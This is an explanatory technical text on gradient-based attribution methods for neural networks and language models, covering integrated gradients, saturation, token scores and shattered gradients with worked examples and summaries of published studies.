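For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2), because each feature's derivative is the other's value. If x₂ fell to −1, the derivative for x₁ would also become −1, even though x₁ had not changed. So "raising x₁ raises the output" describes the model at one input. The epoxide groups in steroids were a real example of this.

Interactions also mean that we can't add up the effects of removing individual features to get the effect of removing them together. Setting x₁, x₂, or both to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0. The separate effects add up to 12, but the joint effect is 6. The problem almost disappears for small changes. Raising both features by 0.1 increases the output by 0.51, and the gradient predicts 0.5.

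### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Gradient × input is an attempt to turn sensitivity into attribution. In a linear model each product is exactly the change in the output from setting that feature to zero. For other models, even the total is right only in special cases. If multiplying every feature by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, then differentiating f(cx) = cᵏf(x) with respect to c at c = 1 gives

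x · ∇f(x) = k f(x).

ReLU networks without biases have k = 1, which is why their products add up to the output. The function x₁x₂ has k = 2, so at (2, 3) its products add up to 12, twice the output.

Even when the products of each input and its gradient add up to the output, a single product may not equal the drop in output when that input is set to zero. The small ReLU network from the first section, 3 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has an output of 15 at (1, 2), and its products are 3 and 12. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 10, not 12, because the second ReLU becomes active and adds 2.

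The products also depend on where each feature's scale has its zero, as the example of Celsius and kelvins showed. Kindermans and colleagues turned this into a test. They added a constant m to every input and changed the first layer's bias from b to b − wᵀm. Each unit then computes

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b,

exactly as before, so every prediction and every gradient stays the same. But the product for each feature changes by its derivative times the shift.

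For example, suppose the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ is given an image with one white pixel and one black pixel, coded as 1 and 0. The output is 3, and the products of gradient and input are (3, 0). If white is 0 and black is −1 instead, the equivalent model is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5. Its output is still 3, but the products are now (0, −2), so all the credit has moved from the white pixel to the black one.

Kindermans and colleagues made the same change of coding for a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The two codings produced identical plain gradient maps but different gradient × input maps. When they then used a checkerboard image as the constant shift, a checkerboard appeared in the gradient × input maps even though the network's predictions hadn't changed.

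A new pixel coding does give zero a new meaning, so one could argue that the explanation should change too. But this means that whoever chose the coding also chose the baseline, probably without intending to. We can fix this by choosing a baseline x′ explicitly and multiplying the gradient by x − x′. If the baseline is a black image, adding the same constant to it and the input leaves x − x′ unchanged.

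For nearly linear models, gradient × input with a stated baseline is also close to what many other attribution methods give. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a result for all methods with three properties. Completeness means the features' shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sensitivity here means a feature that never affects the output gets a share of zero. Linearity means the shares for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' shares.

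The argument splits the model into its first-order approximation at x and a remainder R. By linearity, we can attribute the two parts separately. The first-order part is a constant plus one term wⱼxⱼ per feature. For each term, sensitivity gives every other feature zero, so completeness forces the whole amount wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) onto feature j. The shares are therefore

∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + (shares of R),

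where ⊙ means "multiply entry by entry". For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the first part is (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (½, ½), so the shares of the remainder are (−½, −½), which is a large correction even for such a simple function.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the correction under one more condition, that changing the model's outputs by at most δ changes the shares by at most Lδ. The correction then has length at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and M is the largest curvature of the model. A linear model has M = 0, so all these methods agree exactly on it.

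The bound is much less informative for deep networks. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d/2 is about 75,000, so M would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Integrated gradients doesn't meet the extra condition, because two models can have almost equal outputs and very different slopes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest covering ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing becomes finer, and the bound grows with it. The result is still useful for nearly linear models. The shared properties of several attribution methods force them to agree on such a model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

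### From embedding gradients to token scores

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it isn't possible to differentiate with respect to a word. The derivatives belong to the numbers in the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, and there are several ways to combine them into one score. Suppose a token has the embedding e = (1, 2) and the gradient g = (4, −2):

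| Score | Calculation | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √(4² + (−2)²) | 4.47 | Largest change in the output per unit of change in the embedding |
| Signed product, e · g | 1 × 4 + 2 × (−2) | 0 | Estimated fall in the output if zeros replace the embedding |
| Norm of the products | √(4² + (−4)²) | 5.66 | Combined size of the separate products, ignoring their signs |

The gradient norm has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports the output from one that opposes it. The signed product of the gradient and the token's embedding can, but it depends on where zero lies in the embedding space, and the zero vector usually isn't the embedding of any token. Papers use the name "Input × Gradient" for both this signed product and the norm of the elementwise products.

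*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used the signed product to compare 239 language models. For 1,200 multiple-choice questions, it calculated the score of every question token for the log-probability of each answer. Because the models split text into tokens differently, it spread each token's score evenly over its characters, then added up the scores of the characters in each word. It used the resulting profiles to predict whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. These predictions were 87% accurate, against 82% for the best of five other methods. This is good evidence that token gradients contain stable information about a model, but a profile can identify a model without correctly explaining any of its answers.

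A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to the input, which is less useful for text than for images. Slightly darkening a pixel gives another image, but tokens are isolated points in the embedding space. A vector 1% of the way from "good" to "bad" doesn't correspond to any word, so nobody can type it. We can estimate the effect of replacing one token with another as (e′ − e) · g, where e′ is the new embedding. If e′ = (2, 1) in the example, the estimate is (1, −1) · (4, −2) = 6, although the signed product was zero. But this relies on the first-order approximation across the whole distance between the two words, where it may not hold.

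In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by considering actual replacements. Their score for a token is

log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)].

The denominator is the average probability of the response when each token in the vocabulary is put in that position, weighted by how well the token fits the rest of the prompt. In one prompt, a passage about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage", and Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused answer. The second half of the label had a negative score, and the calculation favoured a token that would turn the label into something like "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. A gradient norm could have marked the label as influential, but it would not have identified the replacement.

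The drawback is computing time, since the calculation must cover the whole vocabulary for every position. Shilpika and colleagues report that, on six small models, their score usually did better than, or nearly as well as, Input × Gradient and four other methods. The comparison used only seven prompts, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking.

### Attributing more than one logit

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so explaining the logit of one token can miss most of the prediction. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, January 2026) extends the gradient norm to other aspects of the output. The model's last layer produces a vector y, and the logits are Wy, where W has one row per vocabulary token. If Jₜ is the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of input token t, the token's score is ‖vᵀJₜ‖ for a chosen direction v. One backward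 pass gives the scores of all the input tokens.

Semantic Scope sets v to the row of W for a target word, so the score is the norm of the gradient of that word's logit, as in the table above.

Fisher Scope measures the effect on the whole distribution. The obvious approach would be to differentiate the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. But this divergence has its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is always zero. Liu and colleagues use its second-order behaviour instead. For a small change δ to the embedding, the divergence is approximately

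½ δᵀJₜᵀFJₜδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where p is the vector of probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. Fisher Scope sets v to the leading eigenvector of F, which is the direction in which a small change to y alters the distribution most.

With a vocabulary of two words, F equals p₁p₂(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ, where w₁ and w₂ are the rows of W. The direction v lies along w₁ − w₂, so Fisher Scope ranks the input tokens by the gradient norm of the logit difference z₁ − z₂. Fisher Scope therefore extends the logit-difference remedy from two classes to a full vocabulary. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change F but can change the Semantic Scope score.

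Temperature Scope sets v to y divided by the length of y, so it measures each token's effect on that length. If y doubles in length without changing direction, every logit doubles. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. So the score reflects the token's influence on the model's confidence, but it ignores any change in the direction of y.

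The wider scores help when there are several good continuations. In one forecasting example, the model spread its probability over about 20 plausible numbers. Semantic Scope explained only the number that turned out to be correct, "84", while Temperature Scope explained how concentrated the forecast was. In a translation of Dante, the model also spread its probability over several phrasings, and Fisher Scope traced the prediction to the relevant Italian phrase without needing a target word.

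In a Semantic Scope example that Liu and colleagues present as potential political bias, "Columbia" had the most influence on the logit for "liberal". Because the score is a norm, it doesn't show whether "Columbia" raised or lowered that logit. A more direct test would be to replace "Columbia" with the names of other universities and compare the probabilities of "liberal".

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring tokens mattered. They replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens with zeros and measured how much the correct token's log-probability fell. They used six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters and two datasets, one of stories and one of German–English translations. The best Scope significantly outperformed the better of Input × Gradient and integrated gradients in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but most margins were small. For Llama-3.2-1B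 on the stories, the scores were 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for Input × Gradient and 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it sets the best of three Scopes against the best of two older methods on the same passages.

### How token scores compare

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For film reviews from the IMDb and SST2 datasets, the prompt told the model to answer only "Positive" or "Negative". For a third dataset, BoolQ, the model received a passage and a question and had to answer only "true" or "false".

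In the deletion test, Huang and Chan removed tokens in steps of 5%, starting with the highest scores, and recorded how often the answer flipped. More flips are better, because they suggest that the method found tokens the model needed. In the insertion test, they added the highest-scoring tokens first, and fewer flips are better. The averages over the three datasets were:

| Method | Llama, deletion (higher is better) | Llama, insertion (lower is better) | Mistral, deletion (higher is better) | Mistral, insertion (lower is better) |
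|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| Attention weights | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

Value Zeroing blanks out each token's internal representation in turn and measures the effect. It took 45 seconds per IMDb review on Llama, while the plain gradient took 0.6 seconds. No method was best in every case. Multiplying the gradient by the input helped on Llama but made almost no difference on Mistral.

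The averages don't show how much the results differed between tasks. On BoolQ with Llama, deleting the tokens with the largest plain gradients gave a score of 0.296, well above the 0.229 for random deletion. On IMDb it gave 0.168, slightly below the random score of 0.177. This may be because sentiment often depends on combinations of words. In a negative review with the phrase "very little positive", several methods tended to pick out "positive" or nearby tokens and could miss the phrase as a whole.

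Larger models don't remove the difficulty. On Llama-3.1-70B, Huang and Chan randomly blanked out tokens, giving higher-scoring tokens a greater chance of removal and keeping the expected number removed the same for every method. Averaged over five datasets, the model's predictions changed by 0.385 for the plain gradient, 0.372 for Input × Gradient and 0.377 for random scores. When a particular prompt matters, it is safer to use the gradient to choose a few candidate tokens, then replace each with plausible words and run the model again.

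## When an important input has a small gradient

A feature can determine a prediction and still have a gradient close to zero. This effect, called saturation, happens when the output has levelled off before the feature reaches its actual value, so a small change in the feature barely changes the output. A ranking by gradient size puts such a feature near the bottom, so anyone who uses the ranking to decide which features to test will probably never test it.

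The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) is a simple example. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, while its derivative, 5e^(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. At x = 1 the gradient gives a fair estimate for a small change and a very poor one for a large change:

| x lowered from 1 to | Fall predicted by the gradient | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.361 |
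| 0 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product at x = 1 is also 0.034.

Saturation also occurs when features duplicate one another. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so either feature alone can bring the output to 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0). Setting one feature to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

### Saturation in trained networks

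In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues measured how common saturation was in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, multiplied all the pixel values by a factor α that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and plotted the probability of the top class. The curve flattened for every image, usually at about α = 0.2. It flattened even when the final probability was well below 1.

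The softmax confidence factor alone could have flattened the curves, so the researchers also plotted the logit, which levelled off too. The activations in the intermediate layers also levelled off, as measured by their distance from the activations for the original photograph.

One photograph shows how this affects gradient maps. GoogLeNet labelled it "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction evidently didn't depend on them. In the blacked-out image, most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera.

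Dimmed copies of the photograph suggest that saturation produced this map. At low brightness, the gradients were much larger on average, and the largest ones lay on the camera. At full brightness, they were nearly zero on average, and the area above the camera had become more prominent. The softmax factor can't explain the map, because it shrinks the gradients of all pixels in the same proportion. A saliency map is usually rescaled to its own largest value, which makes small gradients look as important as large ones. The small gradients at full brightness may still have been correct measures of sensitivity.

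The extent of saturation varied between models. Sundararajan and colleagues also tested a recurrent language model by scaling the embeddings of ten words at once, and the probability of the next word was flat near α = 1 in nearly all of 20 passages. In a network that predicts whether molecules bind to a protein, the output was flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well.

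### Comparing a small gradient with a larger change

A small gradient can mean that a feature is unimportant or that it has saturated. Making a larger change can distinguish the two: we move the feature to a chosen reference value in perhaps ten steps and plot the output beside the straight line that the gradient predicts. If the curve follows the line, the small gradient predicts the feature's effect well over the whole range. If the output hardly moves at first and then drops, as in the table above, the feature has saturated. Plotting a logit difference instead of a probability keeps the softmax factor out of the result.

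Testing one feature at a time can miss duplicates, as the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) shows, so it helps to remove related features together, such as all the pixels of an object in a photograph or all the mentions of a name in a text. The values that replace them also have to be plausible, because the output can change simply because the input has become strange.

The brightness experiment on GoogLeNet is the equivalent for a whole input. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) recommends plotting both the output and the size of the gradient along the path from the reference input to the actual one.

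### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues built an attribution method from the gradients at these intermediate inputs. When the output has levelled off at the actual input, the gradient there is uninformative, but the method also uses gradients from earlier on the route, where the output was still rising.

Let x′ be the baseline and x the input. The points on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α between 0 and 1. The integrated gradient of feature i is

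IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the average derivative along the line times the distance the feature travels.

These shares add up to the change in the output. To see why, write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output along the line. Each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

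f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ,

which is the completeness property. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) with baseline 0, the single feature receives 0.993 instead of the gradient's 0.034. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both derivatives are 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Each feature therefore receives ½, although removing either one alone has no effect.

Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, but that condition is slightly too weak. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so its integrated gradient is zero even though its output rises by 1. The function must also have no jumps, a condition that ordinary ReLU networks meet but models that round their inputs or use decision trees do not.

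### How many steps to use

A computer replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With five steps on f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the gradients at the end of each step are 1.84, 0.68, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.03. Their average is 0.58, so the calculation misses 42% of the true value. The result depends heavily on where in each step we take the gradient:

| Point used in each step | 5 steps | 50 steps |
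|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| End | 0.58 | 0.944 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.993 |
| Exact value | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Evaluating the gradient at the midpoints of five steps is more accurate here than evaluating it at the ends of fifty, and it takes a tenth of the computation. The formula in the 2016 paper uses the end of each step, where the slope of a curve that levels off is smallest within that step.

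Completeness provides a check on this error, since the shares should add up to approximately f(x) − f(x′). In a language-model example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the shares of four words added up to 0.5322 for a predicted probability of 0.5307. A large mismatch shows that more steps are needed, but a close match is weaker evidence that the shares are accurate, because errors in different features can cancel.

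Some recent work on language models uses very few steps. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used five steps to find the three tokens that most favoured a desired answer over an undesired one, and the three that most opposed it. It then used these tokens to adjust the model's internal activations. Removing the opposing tokens made two models prefer the desired answer more strongly, and removing the supporting tokens had the opposite effect. The scores were therefore good enough to pick out influential tokens, but this doesn't show that their sizes were accurate.

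### Do integrated gradients find the important inputs?

Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with plain gradients by ranking the pixels of 150 random photographs with each method. They blacked out the top 5,000 pixels, about 10% of each image, in batches of 100 and recorded how far the probability of the top class fell. It fell further on average when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients.

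They warn that the altered images often look unnatural, so the probability may have dropped because GoogLeNet was not trained on anything like them. The test also favours integrated gradients over plain gradients. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give a pixel that is already black a share of zero, because its value is the same in the baseline and the image. Plain gradients can rank that pixel highly, even though blacking it out does not change the image.

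A second test used 100 photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. In 82 of them, integrated gradients put a larger fraction of the attribution inside the box, but the average improvement was only 8.4 percentage points. Attribution outside the box is not always a mistake, either. For a cabbage butterfly, the map also highlighted the leaf, which may have helped the network recognise the butterfly.

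The language-model results are easier to interpret. Given "the shareholders claimed more", the model predicted "than". Integrated gradients gave "more" a share of 0.66, but the plain gradient score for "more" was −0.0009.

The method exposed a design flaw in the molecule network. Several carbon atoms with different neighbours received the same share, 0.0043. The researchers traced this to the network's single convolution layer, which couldn't distinguish atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds. The network's predictions were accurate enough that nobody would have noticed the problem from its test results.

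This evidence doesn't show that integrated gradients are better in general. They scored slightly worse on average than plain gradients in Huang and Chan's 2026 deletion tests on two much larger language models. Correcting for saturation involves new choices, each of which can introduce errors.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines what the attribution measures. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the feature's attribution is 0.993 with a baseline of 0 and 0.075 with a baseline of 0.5. Both values are correct, and they differ because most of the rise in f happens before x reaches 0.5.

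A black baseline works poorly for photographs in which dark areas matter. In a picture of a black cat, the black pixels receive no credit, however strongly the network depends on them. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives. The mean of the training images is a nearly uniform grey, which is also unusual for a photograph. A blurred copy of the input keeps its colours but removes its detail. Expected gradients averages the result over many baselines from the training data, so the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary image but combines many comparisons into one result.

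A realistic baseline can make the question more specific. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied why language models report high confidence in wrong answers. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt, identical except that it contained the correct answer, and used integrated gradients to score the connections between parts of the model. If they had used a prompt with meaningless tokens instead, the scores would have mixed the effect of the nonsense with the effect of the answer.

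In Llama-3.2-3B, several early layers had importance scores among the ten highest of any component, but replacing their activations one at a time had no effect on confidence. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these layers only pass the signal on. But the test may have missed their effect, because it replaced activations only at the final token, and early layers may matter mainly at the answer's tokens.

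### Choosing the path

Even when both endpoints are realistic, the points between them may not be. A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, but a point halfway between two token embeddings usually isn't a token, and no molecule contains 0.4 of a carbon atom. The network can compute outputs for such unrealistic points, but those outputs were never checked during training, and the attribution depends on their gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues defend using these points on the grounds that the network's operations accept any number and that the scaled features stay between 0 and 1.

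Completeness also holds for other paths if the function has no jumps. The total depends only on the endpoints, but its division among the features depends on the path. An example is f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ receives the whole increase of 1. If x₂ moves first, x₁ receives it. The straight line divides it equally, as the first section showed.

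The straight line has the advantage of treating interchangeable features equally. Sarpong and Commey describe two alternatives to it. Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients to choose a path, which can give interchangeable features different shares. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it, so the intermediate images look more natural.

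### Attribution from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients is meant to use the part of the path where the output rises. Miglani and colleagues found that the flat part often contributes more to the attribution. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with a baseline of zeros and the logit of the labelled class as the output. For each image, they split the path at the point where the logit first reached 90% of its total rise and calculated a separate attribution for each part.

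The last two columns of the table give a score for the pixel ranking, where higher is better. The score is based on the gap between the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the effect of removing the lowest-ranked pixels first.

| Network | Average position of the split | Size of the flat part's attribution relative to the rising part's | Ranking score, rising part only | Ranking score, whole path |
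|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 |

By completeness, the shares from the flat part add up to only 10% of the rise. Individual shares can still be large because positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose both features increase at a rate of 1 and the gradient is (5, −4.9). The output rises at a rate of only 0.1, but the first feature's share grows at a rate of 5 and the second's falls at a rate of 4.9.

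A flat curve therefore doesn't imply a small gradient for every pixel. In the brightness experiment on GoogLeNet, making a photograph brighter eventually stops changing the output, but individual pixels may still affect it. Miglani and colleagues found that the gradient norm stayed well above zero in the flat part. Sundararajan and colleagues found gradients near zero there, but they differentiated probabilities, and the softmax factor probably accounts for some of the difference.

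The two parts of the path also produced different maps. For Inception-v3, their cosine similarity was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 means the maps have identical proportions and 0 means they are unrelated. The map from the flat part looked noisier and changed more when the researchers added small disturbances to the image.

Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the rising part, so the shares add up to 90% of the total. It improved the ranking score for all three networks, but the ranking test replaced pixels with zeros, the same value as the baseline, so it has the same weaknesses as the 2016 test. The 90% threshold is also arbitrary. It still makes sense to calculate both versions when a plot of the path shows a long flat stretch, and to distrust features that rank highly in only one.

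### What a complete and linear method can miss

Integrated gradients has another limit that a better baseline or path cannot remove. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that when an attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients is, and the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for most neural networks, attributions can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model responds to changes near the input. Sarpong and Commey overstate this theorem when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

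A small example shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1 for every feature, and consider the function

h(x₁) = 2x₁(1 − x₁).

If a function h depends only on x₁ and equals zero at both the baseline and the input, then its integrated gradients attributions sum to zero by completeness. Features that h doesn't use receive zero, so x₁ must also receive zero. Because integrated gradients is linear, adding h to any model leaves every attribution unchanged.

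However, the slope of h at x₁ = 1 is −2. If the original model is f = x₁, its slope there is 1, and the slope of f + h is −1. Raising x₁ slightly therefore increases the output of f and decreases the output of f + h, yet x₁ receives a share of 1 in both. Adding a suitable multiple of h to f can produce any slope at this point, so the share does not determine whether the output rises or falls as x₁ increases.

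The theorem depends on its assumption about the class of models. If every possible model were linear, adding h would be impossible and the share would determine the slope. The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in trained networks. In both examples, the plain gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes, and running the model on a few altered inputs measures the effect of larger ones. Integrated gradients can't replace the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, though they can correct a misleading attribution.

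### Paths with no gradient at all

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which both methods return zero. The function is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the input is (0, 0) and the baseline is (−1, −1). The sum inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2 along the path from the baseline to the input, so the output and the gradient are zero throughout. Yet raising x₁ from 0 to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

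Zero is the correct attribution here because the output is the same at the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to divide between the features. Pramanik and colleagues treat the zero as a failure of integrated gradients, but it is misleading only if read as showing that the features could not matter. Testing whether they could requires a change large enough to cross the threshold.

### Using curvature

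The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes. It is most useful where a slope passes through zero. For x₁x₂ at (0, 0), the gradient is (0, 0), but the second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 1. This correctly predicts that raising both features by 0.5 raises the output by 0.25. Integrated Hessians, which Sarpong and Commey describe, averages second derivatives along paths to divide the change in the output among pairs of features.

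Curvature helps less with saturation because it usually shrinks along with the slope. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the second derivative is −0.168. Including it raises the predicted effect of removing the feature from 0.034 to 0.118, but the true effect is 0.993. The second derivatives are also zero in the ReLU example. Pramanik and colleagues also motivate their method with the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z, but at z = −10 its slope and second derivative are both about 0.000045.

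HETA, their method for language models, adds two other measurements to curvature. To score a token's influence on the next word, it calculates

gate × (½ × curvature + ½ × divergence).

The gate measures the token's share of the information flowing through the model's attention layers to the next word. The divergence is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. It directly measures the effect of a large change to the input, so it can detect influence even where every derivative is zero.

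A prompt of 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has about 2.1 million inputs, so its full Hessian would have more than four trillion entries. HETA avoids constructing this matrix by computing its products with random vectors of +1s and −1s. In the published formula, each random vector covers one token, and the calculation keeps only the part of the product that belongs to that token. This measures how the token's own numbers interact but omits its interactions with other tokens, which were one of the reasons for using the Hessian.

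Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It scored higher than every method it was compared with, but the size of its lead depended on the test. On the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients scored 1.87 on a measure that perturbs tokens according to their scores. On a standard deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, integrated gradients scored 0.52, and the best other method scored 0.59.

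A third result is hard to interpret. The researchers joined a passage of fiction to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by the share of attribution it gave to the relevant science words minus the share it gave to the fiction. The shares add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 1, but the researchers report 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J.

It is also unclear how much the curvature contributes. The faithfulness error was 0.254 with curvature alone, 0.179 with divergence alone and 0.108 with an equal mixture. Curvature alone was also the least stable version when the researchers added noise to the embeddings. On the perturbation measure, however, it did slightly better than divergence alone, with 2.89 against 2.23.

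Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA took 455 seconds and up to 53 gigabytes of memory to process 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens on GPT-J. An approximate version that simplifies the Hessian and processes the text in overlapping windows took 245 seconds and 32 gigabytes, and its deletion score fell only from 0.61 to 0.58. They put the extra running time at about 1.4 times that of gradient or masking methods, but give no running times for those methods. They also report the same 455 seconds for prompts half as long. That is less than half a second per prompt, which seems too short even for masking 512 tokens one by one in a model this size. Before using HETA, it is worth measuring its running time and checking whether masking alone identifies the same tokens.

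## When the gradient changes erratically

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a tiny ripple. Its output never differs from x by more than 0.01, so on a plot from 0 to 1 it is hard to tell apart from x. But its derivative is

f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x),

which swings between −9 and 11 and completes a cycle every 0.0063 units. The derivative is negative at 47% of inputs, although raising x by more than 0.02 always raises the output.

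Each of these derivatives gives an accurate approximation over a short enough distance. At x = 0, where the derivative is 11, the first-order approximation predicts that raising x by 0.001 raises the output by 0.011, and the true rise is 0.009. For a step of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 1.1, but the true rise is 0.095. An explanation based on one such gradient depends mostly on where in the ripple the input lies.

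### How deep networks produce ripples

A network needs only a few ReLUs to compute a function like this. Between 0 and 1, the function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, because the first copy's output covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks and the steepness of the slopes. Ten copies, with 20 ReLUs in total, give 512 peaks with slopes of ±1,024. Adding 0.01 times this zigzag to x gives a function that stays within 0.01 of x, but whose derivative alternates between 11.24 and −9.24. A network with one hidden layer would need about a thousand ReLUs to compute the same function, because each ReLU adds at most one kink.

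Random weights also produce erratic gradients in deep networks. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, moving to the next input switched only a few units on or off, so the derivative changed in small random steps, like a random walk. With 24 layers, the derivative resembled white noise, with each value unrelated to the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients "shattered".

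Their explanation starts from the fact that a gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path counts only if every unit on it is active. When the weights are random and independent, the products along two different paths are uncorrelated. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs therefore depends on how many paths are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. Half of the units active for the first input are then active for the second, and a path through L layers needs all L of its units, so the correlation is

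(½)ᴸ.

This is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. With the usual scaling of the weights, the layer alone preserves the variance of the gradient but halves the covariance between the gradients at two inputs. The skip connection preserves both. Together they multiply the variance by 2 and the covariance by 1½, so each layer multiplies the correlation by ¾. After 24 layers the correlation is about 0.001, which is about 17,000 times the value without skip connections.

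Combining skip connections with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, slows the decline much further. The correlation then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1 before adding it to the skip connection.

These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The assumption about active units also fits two unrelated photographs better than two nearly identical ones, which share far more active units. So we can't use the formula to work out how quickly the gradient changes around a single photograph.

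For trained networks, the most direct evidence comes from Smilkov and colleagues, who plotted the derivatives for one pixel along a path between two images that look the same. The derivatives fluctuated substantially, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient, although the network classified every image along the path correctly. The plot covers only one pixel in one photograph, so it shows that the effect occurs but not how common it is.

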